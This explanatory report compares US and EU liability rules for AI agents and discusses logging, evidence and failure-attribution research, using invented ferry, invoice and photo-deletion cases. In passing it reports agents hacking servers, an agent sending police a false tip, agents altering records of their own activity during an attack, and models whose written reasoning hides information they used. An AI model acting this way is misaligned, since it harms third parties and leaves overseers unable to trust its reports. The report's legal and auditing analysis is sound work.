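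### One ferry booking under both bills

Suppose a developer tests its AI agent before release and finds that the agent sometimes breaks into websites that block it. The developer adds some safeguards and describes the result on page 61 of a public safety report. A travel company builds the agent into its booking service, and nobody there reads the report. A customer asks for the cheapest ferry to an island on Saturday. The ferry company's site is slow, so the agent breaks into the server and corrupts the booking records while looking for prices. Repairs and lost sales cost the ferry company $400,000.

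| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, if its safeguards were not reasonable. Otherwise probably nobody under this bill. | The developer |
| What the ferry company must prove | The AI agent hacked its server; the developer lacked reasonable safeguards; and the developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack | The developer's AI agent caused the damage, and what it cost |
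| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the developer, which has the test results, the safeguards it considered and its reasons for rejecting any of them | The ferry company has its server logs. The developer or the travel company has the log of what the AI agent did. |

Under the first bill, page 61 is enough to show that the developer knew, because the developer wrote that page. The dispute would be about safeguards. The ferry company's lawyers would want to know whether engineers had proposed stronger ones, what they would have cost and who turned them down. The lawyers could get records of this only by suing and demanding them, and the developer would resist.

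The travel company would probably not be liable under the first bill, because leaving a public report unread is careless but not knowing or reckless. If a manager had suspected what was on page 61 and told the staff not to open the report, a court could treat that as wilful blindness. If somebody had read page 61 and launched the service anyway, the company could be liable for reckless deployment. The customer, who only wanted a ferry, would owe nothing under either bill.

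If the developer had never run the test, the ferry company would have to show under the first bill that the developer should have known of the hacking ability, perhaps from incidents involving similar models. The result under Trahan's draft would not change, because liability there doesn't depend on what the developer knew.

The bills differ most when the developer has taken reasonable care. Suppose that, without safeguards, an AI agent would break into 50 companies a year, costing each $400,000. Reasonable safeguards reduce that to 5, and nobody knows how to prevent the rest. Under the first bill, those 5 companies bear the remaining $2 million in losses. Under the CLAIM Act, the developer pays and can spread the cost across its customers. Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk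 to third parties.

Strict liability seems fairer to a ferry company that never chose to deal with an AI agent. The developer and its customers benefit from the agent, so they should pay for the accidents that remain.

### California's AB 316

California has already passed a more modest law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, which bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm".

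AB 316 would stop both the developer and the travel company from blaming the AI agent for choosing to break in. But it gives the ferry company no new claim, so the ferry company would still have to prove negligence or a defective product, and California's limits on recovering purely financial losses would still apply. The defendants could also argue that they could not have foreseen the intrusion. That argument would fail for the developer, which had foreseen the intrusion on page 61, but might work for the travel company.

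Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. The defence that an AI agent acted independently seems to have little support in either party, but without it courts would still have to decide which of the companies pays.

### The AI LEAD Act's rule for deployers

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, deals with that question directly. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court. Its "deployers" include anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, so the ferry customer would also be a deployer.

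The bill treats deployers rather like shops that sell defective goods. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, a deployer takes on a developer's liability in either of two situations:

1. it makes a "substantial modification" to the system or intentionally misuses it; or
2. the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm.

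In the second situation, the deployer can "stand in" for the developer and owe what the developer would have owed. If neither situation applies and the developer is a party to the case, the court must dismiss the deployer.

The travel company would normally drop out of the case, since it neither modified nor misused the AI agent. But if the developer had gone bankrupt, the travel company could owe the whole $400,000. It could then ask the developer for reimbursement, but that claim would be worth little against a bankrupt company. Kahn's October newsletter also reported that one AI company, the chatbot maker Character.AI, had filed for bankruptcy.

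Many states have a similar rule for retailers. It protects victims well but is worse at dividing blame, because the travel company's liability would depend on whether the developer could pay, not on what the travel company knew or did. In the deposit case, the accounting firm had received two complaints and turned off human approval of payments. If the developer had supplied that setting, switching it off would hardly be a substantial modification. The court would then have to dismiss the firm, which looks most at fault, as long as the developer was in the case and solvent. The tenants might still sue the firm for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

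The AI LEAD Act could make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) quotes the phrase "failure to exercise reasonable care" from the Act, which puts much of it closer to negligence than to Trahan's draft. The developer in the ferry case would therefore cite page 61 in its defence, as a warning it had given and the travel company had ignored. The ferry company would answer that warning the travel company did nothing to protect the business whose server the agent broke into.

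The AI LEAD Act would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, if the victim sued after its passage. The criminal part of the Hawley-Murphy bill could not apply to earlier conduct, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### The case for existing law

The Trump administration says it wants AI companies to be liable under existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control.

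Ohm gave senators a good argument for part of this position. Judge-made law has adapted to new technology for centuries, he said, and state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could apply to AI agents. Courts can also wait for an accident and examine what happened, while a legislature has to guess what will happen. But Ohm also wanted new legislation, partly because hacking laws require proof of an intent that only people have.

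Bessent's sentence describes the CLAIM Act better than it describes current law. Today, creators are liable for what they build only if somebody proves carelessness, a defect or a guilty state of mind. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

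Lawsuits also depend on victims finding out. Early in October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal AI agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and tried to fill in visa applications. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the incomplete applications had no effect. Kahn reports that Anthropic told the governments involved months after the incidents, having apparently only just found them in its logs. The incidents caused no loss worth suing over, and people outside Anthropic could not have known to sue until the company disclosed them.

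The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October by warning companies to disclose incidents immediately. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification" but did not specify the consequences. Without a duty to report, a policy that relies on lawsuits will miss many incidents, and creating that duty would probably require the kind of new rule the administration wants to avoid.

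### Weil's reply

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, agrees with the administration that policy should rely heavily on liability to address harm from AI. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he argued that liability suits AI better than a tax, because people can often trace the harm to a particular system and the companies behind it. But he disagrees with the administration about whether existing law is good enough. He told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

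On 30 October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In an earlier talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he proposed handling those risks through strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

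The punitive damages address a problem that strict liability does not solve. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a $1 trillion judgment is not much worse for it than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Weil would make the company pay for having run the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $5 million accident that reveals the same weakness. To make the developer face the full $10 million in advance, a court would have to add $100 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because it happens only one time in ten.

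This is clever, but courts would find it hard to apply. Nobody can estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster with much confidence, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large. The award in the example is also 20 times the actual loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Compulsory insurance is less ambitious but more practical. It would at least ensure that there was money for ordinary accidents, and an insurer would want to see the test results before setting a price.

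### Objections from industry and its allies

OpenAI has avoided taking a public position on Hawley's bill. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company looked forward to working on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about losing to China. The libertarian magazine Reason argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy.

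Kahn raises more specific doubts about strict liability. It might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. In the ferry case, for example, if the developer has to pay for every accident at the travel company, it has a reason to stop supplying travel companies and sell ferry tickets itself, where it can control how the agent works. It could instead charge riskier customers more, but it would need to know a good deal about how they use the agent.

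The open-source objection is more serious. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone can run it on their own computers. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Under strict liability, a developer that earns nothing from a download and cannot see or stop what users do with the model might prefer not to publish, even without a ban.

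The Hawley-Murphy bill might still hold these developers liable. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer knows this when publishing it. A court would have to decide whether removable safeguards are reasonable. If they are not, the developer of any open-weight model with a known hacking ability would be liable for hacking by AI agents built on it, much as under Trahan's draft.

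## The European Union: duties to keep records and the cost of missing them

In the ferry case, the developer held most of the evidence about its own safeguards. Two European Union laws could help with this problem. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs of what some AI systems do. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, lets a court presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence. But neither law would help the tenants in the deposit case, because the logging duties don't start until December 2027 and the directive doesn't cover lost money.

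### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others have an intended use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement.

*Article 12* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies spot risks and monitor how the system is working. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so developers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves what to record.

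Article 19, reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, applies to the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise.

Deployers have the same duty to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* adds a duty to monitor. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. An employer that noticed its AI hiring agent rejecting nearly everyone over fifty would have to report the problem and stop using the agent. "Reason to think" is close to constructive knowledge, so the employer could not excuse itself by saying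 that nobody had drawn the obvious conclusion. The report would also give the provider specific knowledge, which the accounting firm never gave the developer in the deposit case.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the duties start, and which AI agents escape them

The duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. AI agents change often, so the exemption may not last long for most, although companies will probably argue about whether swapping in a new model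 counts as a significant change.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission says in its FAQ that the existing definitions cover them. It also repeats an estimate, made when it proposed the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. An AI agent that only pays invoices or books ferries would normally be among them, since neither task is in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose matches a listed use. People who use an AI agent privately, as Andrew did at the gym, don't count as deployers. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which probably excludes OpenAI's hacking tests.

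General-purpose AI agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them. An AI agent sold as able to do "any office job" could therefore be high-risk, because screening job applicants is an office job. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft treats linked agents as one system, so splitting the screening among several small agents would not avoid the classification. The guidelines are not binding, but if courts follow them, the logging duties will apply to many more AI agents than the 85% estimate suggests.

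A business can also become a provider unintentionally. If it uses an ordinary AI agent to screen job applicants, Article 25 gives it the provider's duties. Article 19 requires it to keep only the logs it controls, and the detailed ones may be on the original developer's servers. The developer must cooperate with the new provider, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

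### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, extend this to software used through the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

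The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched that day. A correction in May changed the date to 8 December.

A company that puts its own name on an AI agent counts as its manufacturer, even if another company built it. The maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, can be liable too, and so can the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A victim can collect full compensation from any one of them. Free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a business is exempt.

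The manufacturer's actual knowledge hardly matters. A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but not if it merely failed to look. The developer in the deposit case could not use this defence, because its own tests had revealed the weakness. It also could not pay less on the ground that a forger had exploited the weakness, since a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

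### One claim, with the log and without it

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent, first sold in February 2027, to remove duplicate photos from her home computer. The next morning 9,000 family photos are missing, and most had no copy. A specialist recovers them for €2,400. She sues the company that sells the agent, in a country that has adopted the directive.

She must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Her instruction, the missing files and the specialist's invoice should be enough. Under Article 9, the court then orders the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential and make the company present technical records in a form she can understand.

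Suppose the company discloses the log, and it shows that the agent compared file names without opening the files. Cameras reuse names such as IMG_0001, so the agent deleted different pictures as duplicates. The log would then prove both the defect and its effect. But if the log shows that the agent warned her that the files were not duplicates and she told it to delete them anyway, the court could find no defect, or reduce her compensation because of her own fault.

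If the company produces no log, the reason matters:

| Why there is no log | Effect on her claim under Article 10 |
|---|---|
| The company has it but won't disclose it | The court presumes that the AI agent was defective |
| The company deleted it before she sued | Probably no automatic presumption, because the log is no longer at the company's disposal |
| The AI agent never kept one, although safety law required it to | The court presumes a defect, if the rule was meant to protect against this kind of harm |
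| The AI agent never kept one, and no law required it to | No automatic presumption |

Without an automatic presumption, she can argue that deleting unique photos was an obvious malfunction during normal use. If the court agrees, it must presume a defect. Otherwise, she must show that technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove, and that it is likely. The court then presumes it. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

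A photo-sorting agent is not high-risk, so its maker has no duty under the AI Act to log anything. Even with a high-risk system, a company may be free to delete its logs after six months, while a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that deletes on schedule could end up better off than one that keeps its logs and refuses to disclose them. The directive's wording does not prevent this, but national courts may, perhaps through their own rules on lost evidence.

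### The losses it leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data not used for work, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for work. According to the recitals, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim.

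That excludes most of the harm AI agents have done so far. If the cases discussed earlier had happened in the EU with both laws fully in force, the results would probably have been:

| Case | Would the AI Act require logs? | Would the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | No, if the AI agent was sold only for paying bills | No, because the tenants lost money |
| Workday's screening tools | Yes, because hiring is a listed use | No, because discrimination alone isn't covered |
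| PocketOS's deleted database | No, if the AI agent was sold only for coding | No, because the data belonged to businesses |
| Hugging Face | No, because OpenAI was testing internally | No, because the victim was a company |
| Gym waiting list | No, because booking a class isn't a listed use | No, because the stranger lost only a place in a queue |
| Tumbler Ridge | Only if ChatGPT's general uses made it high-risk | Yes, for deaths and injuries, though OpenAI could argue that its answers were information and not a product |

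ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The directive forbids contracts that exclude a manufacturer's liability for the harm it covers, but it would not help these customers because it does not cover purely financial losses.

### Unfinished national laws and an abandoned directive

Member states have to write a directive into their own law, and Austria is almost certain to miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. In general, a person can't enforce a directive against a private company until it has been written into national law. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and a victim who lost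 compensation because of the delay might be able to sue the Austrian state instead.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims based on fault (Council of the EU, 2024). A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and presumed that the company had breached its duty of care if it refused. In some cases the court could also have presumed that the company's fault had caused what the AI system did. This presumption about causation might have helped the tenants sue the accounting firm for turning off human approval, in a country whose law on fault covers financial loss. They would still have had to prove the fault themselves, because the disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems.

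The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that Parliament is divided, including the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. A Green member argued that if a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative".

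### How American courts deal with lost logs

American plaintiffs can usually get a company's logs through discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant records that the other reasonably requests. Discovery is available in nearly every kind of civil case, including claims for lost money. A company must also preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and they cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order what is necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. The court can tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

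Say the accounting firm's logs delete themselves after 30 days. The tenants' lawyer writes on day 20, but the firm forgets to switch off the deletion. Under the American rule, the tenants don't get the presumption, because the loss was careless rather than intentional. Under the EU directive, the presumption of a defect applies whatever the company's reason for withholding evidence. The American rule covers more kinds of claim, but its most severe penalties require proof of intent. Courts also can't use it to punish a company for never keeping a log, although switching off logging might itself be negligent.

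A court can also order a company to keep records. In May 2025, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers had brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. Judge Stein upheld the order in June, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. In January 2026, he upheld an order to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

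### The privacy objection

This objection is strong against an order as broad as Judge Wang's. Most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not involved in the lawsuit. Many had told ChatGPT about their health or their marriage and had reasonably expected the chats they deleted to be erased. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. It overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum where the two conflict.

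The objection is weaker against keeping a record of an AI agent's actions. To find out how their deposits disappeared, the tenants would need to know which invoice the agent had read, what it had paid and whether anyone had approved the payment. They would not need every conversation the property manager had with it. Even a list of actions can reveal private facts, such as an appointment at a fertility clinic, so companies should restrict who can read it. But six months is too short when a victim has three years to sue. It would be better to keep the list for those three years and delete the conversations much sooner, unless somebody complains.

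## What a log must show to prove knowledge

A complete list of the AI agent's actions, with entries such as "paid $60,000 to new payee", would show the tenants in the deposit case where their money went, but not what anybody at the accounting firm or the developer knew. To prove knowledge, the tenants would also need records of which employee read the earlier complaints, when, and what that employee decided to do about them.

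Records of what a company's employees knew are often kept outside its AI agents' logs, in email, the complaints system, or the tool that sends alerts to staff. A company can therefore keep excellent agent logs and still have little evidence of its employees' knowledge.

### Matching records to legal questions

| Legal question | Record that helps to answer it | What the record may leave open |
|---|---|---|
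| What did the user authorise? | The user's instruction, and the permissions in force at the time | Whether the user understood how broad the permissions were |
| What did the user know? | The exact warning, when it appeared, and what the user clicked | Whether the user read it |
| What did the company know? | For each alert, when the system sent it, who opened it and what they decided | Whether that person understood it |
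| What did the deployer know about the developer's tests? | The results the developer sent, and who at the deployer opened them | Whether the results covered the deployer's own use of the AI agent |
| Who could have stopped the harm? | The controls for pausing or cancelling the task, and who had access to them | Whether anyone had time to use them |

Alerts need the most detailed records, because an unread alert shows at most what the company should have known. Proof that an employee opened the alert is good evidence of actual knowledge, and a note of how the employee decided to respond may show what they thought.

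*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage", a chain of records from the original data to the final effect, with an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. To support a claim about what someone knew, the chain would also need an entry each time information reached a person.

### A forged invoice, entry by entry

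In this invented case, a school buys its supplies through an AI agent. A procurement company, the deployer, sells the service and runs a small fraud desk, and a separate developer built the agent. In May the agent pays a $40,000 invoice that appears to come from the school's usual furniture supplier but lists a forger's bank details.

| | Time | Whose record | Entry | What a court could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
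| 1 | 2 March, 10:15 | Developer | The head of testing opens results showing that the AI agent paid 18 of 200 forged invoices | The developer had actual knowledge of the weakness in general |
| 2 | 9 March, 16:40 | Developer | Emails the results to the deployer | The developer tried to warn the deployer |
| 3 | 11 March, 09:05 | Deployer | The head of payments opens the results | The deployer now had the same general knowledge |
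| 4 | 1 April, 14:20 | User | The school's bursar lets the AI agent pay existing suppliers up to $50,000 | The amount was within the AI agent's authority, but the payee was not |
| 5 | 1 April, 14:21 | User | A warning says the AI agent may miss forged invoices. The bursar clicks "I understand" two seconds later. | The bursar had notice of the general risk but may not have read the warning |
| 6 | 12 May, 11:02 | AI agent | Reads the invoice, writes "supplier verified" and schedules the payment for 13:00 | Nothing about what any person knew |
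| 7 | 12 May, 11:03 | Deployer | A monitor alerts the fraud desk that the supplier's bank account has changed | The deployer should have known that something might be wrong |
| 8 | 12 May, 11:20 | Deployer | An analyst opens the alert and the invoice | A person had seen the evidence |
| 9 | 12 May, 11:26 | Deployer | The analyst writes "Fake. The school can deal with it" and closes the alert without pressing "Hold payment" | The deployer had actual knowledge of this fraud and could have stopped it |
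| 10 | 12 May, 13:00 | AI agent | Sends the $40,000 | The deployer had 94 minutes to act after the analyst's note |

The school has a strong case against the deployer. Assessing alerts was the analyst's job, so the analyst's knowledge counts as the company's. The school could sue for negligence and for aiding and abetting the forger's fraud. A court might extend the rule for banks in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* to a payment service, since the analyst knew of this particular fraud. The deployer's own service sent the money, so the deployer did more than fail to speak up.

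The developer can produce the email of 9 March to answer a claim that it failed to warn anyone. The school might still ask why the developer sold an AI agent that paid 9% of the forgeries in its own tests. The bursar's click could reduce the school's compensation a little, but the April warning was general and not about this invoice.

Without the analyst's two entries, 8 and 9, the log goes straight from an alert at 11:03 to a payment at 13:00. The claim for aiding and abetting then fails, because nothing shows that anyone read the alert or deliberately avoided reading it. The negligence claim survives, because the deployer knew about the weakness in March and apparently left nobody watching the alerts. But in a state such as California, which generally doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, the school might be able to sue only under its contract, which probably limits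 what the deployer has to pay.

Suppose instead that the email of 9 March and the record of its opening are missing. The deployer benefits, because the log no longer shows that it knew of the weakness in advance. The developer loses its best defence, and the claim that it failed to warn anyone becomes much stronger. Companies therefore need good records to prove that they took care and to answer accusations.

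The school's lawyers could question the analyst under oath even if both log entries had disappeared. But the analyst may have handled hundreds of alerts since May, and a note made at 11:26 that morning is far more convincing than the analyst's memory two years later.

### Tying entries to people

If the AI agent had logged in to the bank with the bursar's password, the bank's records would show that the bursar paid the forger. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, warns of this kind of impersonation when companies apply unmodified OAuth 2.0 to AI agents. OAuth is the standard that lets one online service act in a user's account at another. The survey describes a better method, in which the AI agent exchanges the user's credential for an "on-behalf-of" token that names the user and the AI agent separately. The bank's log would then show that the AI agent made the payment and that the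 bursar had authorised it to act.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OAuth and its companion OpenID Connect, which confirms who a user is, to let people delegate authority to an identified AI agent. A digital signature on the delegation makes later changes detectable, so the bursar could prove that the limit was $50,000 and covered only existing suppliers. The signature wouldn't prove that the bursar had thought about forged bank details.

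AI agents can also pass work to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require systems to check the whole chain of delegations and ensure that nobody passes on more authority than they have. If the school's agent handed the payment to a specialist agent, that agent could not spend more than $50,000 either. The proposal also requires explicit consent and recommends time limits. But in April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token whose delegation chain others could verify cryptographically. For some time, courts will probably have to reconstruct the chain from several companies' logs.

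Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, would make access to platforms depend partly on such records. Under their "certified delegation", a platform could not refuse a user's AI agent merely for being automated if it met requirements such as explicit authorisation, revocability and auditability. The platform could still refuse an agent that failed them. In a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity, this would give the developer a reason to keep proper records.

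Records also need to distinguish between employees. If everyone on the deployer's fraud desk shares one login, the log could still show that the company knew about the alert. But suppose one analyst knew the supplier had changed banks, and another knew the supplier had denied doing so. Under *Science Applications*, the school could not combine their knowledge to prove a guilty state of mind, and with a shared login it could not show whether one analyst had read both messages.

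### Keeping the record intact

A company that controls its own log can edit it after an accident. A **hash chain** makes this easier to detect. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before:

hash of entry 9 = H(text of entry 9 + hash of entry 8)

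Here H is the function that calculates the hash. If the deployer rewrote the analyst's note in entry 9, that entry's hash would change and no longer match the one that went into entry 10.

The deployer could get around this by recalculating the chain from entry 9 onwards. To prevent that, it could send the latest hash every hour to an outsider, such as an insurer or a timestamping service. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, because a hash doesn't reveal the text behind it. If the deployer later produced a log with a different hash for noon on 12 May, the school would know the log had changed.

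Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can also use hashes to certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually without having to testify. The other side can still argue that the original was wrong or incomplete.

Incomplete records can be hard to spot. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots at 24 points in simulated tasks, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. They replaced the AI model with a fixed script to test only the snapshots. The hashes matched, and the restored runs started from the same random seed as the original. But when the simulated tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged, and at a 20% failure rate, 20 did. The snapshots had left out how far the original run had got through its sequence of random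 numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every run matched.

The tasks still ended the same way each time, so the divergence did no harm in this experiment. But five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, even when all five differed from what had originally happened. An expert who reran the school's payment five times and got the same result each time could therefore still be wrong about the original payment. The expert would need to check the reruns against an independent record of it, such as the bank's.

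### Whether an AI agent's explanation is reliable

The AI agent wrote "supplier verified" before scheduling the payment. It may have compared the invoice with the supplier's file and overlooked the new account number, or it may never have opened the file. The note alone doesn't show which happened, but the file system's log could show whether the file was opened.

Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, but this reasoning can leave out information they used. In 2025, Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by slipping hints into questions. When the model used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. A court should treat the written reasoning as a lead to check against records of what the AI agent opened, sent and received.

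Investigators depend heavily on agents' written reasoning. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three AI models to find the faulty step in 311 failed runs of a text game. The models succeeded 56% to 59% of the time when they could read the player's written reasoning, and their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points when they couldn't. According to Forlini, METR relied on the same kind of material to work out why AI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, although some of those agents had altered records of their own activity.

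People can also learn facts by reading an AI agent's reasoning. If the school's agent had written "the bank details have changed, but I will pay anyway" and the fraud desk had read it before 13:00, the note would be evidence of what the deployer knew.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The invoice case has one AI agent and a short log. When several agents work together, the log can run to hundreds of steps, and researchers have tried to automate the search for the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 such systems. Three human experts labelled the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

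The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It named the responsible AI agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but the model still found it only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the step.

Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces errors along those links. In one run, a web-browsing AI agent found a correct table of film rankings, but another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the table with a second list, so the system answered that the lists shared five films instead of six. DeFA traced the error to the comparison, as the human experts had. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) work backwards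 from the final result through the points where one AI agent handed work to another. They also tested their method on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps.

| Benchmark | Method | Right AI agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best original results, with GPT-4o (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | DeFA, with GLM-5.2 (2026) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
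| LongRCA | CoLFA, with GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Even with this improvement, DeFA misses the exact step almost half the time, and longer logs remain difficult. One reason is that a later symptom can look worse than the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts are more noticeable than the click that caused them. If one company's agent had clicked the link and another's had tried to recover, blaming the recovery attempts could lead someone to sue the wrong company.

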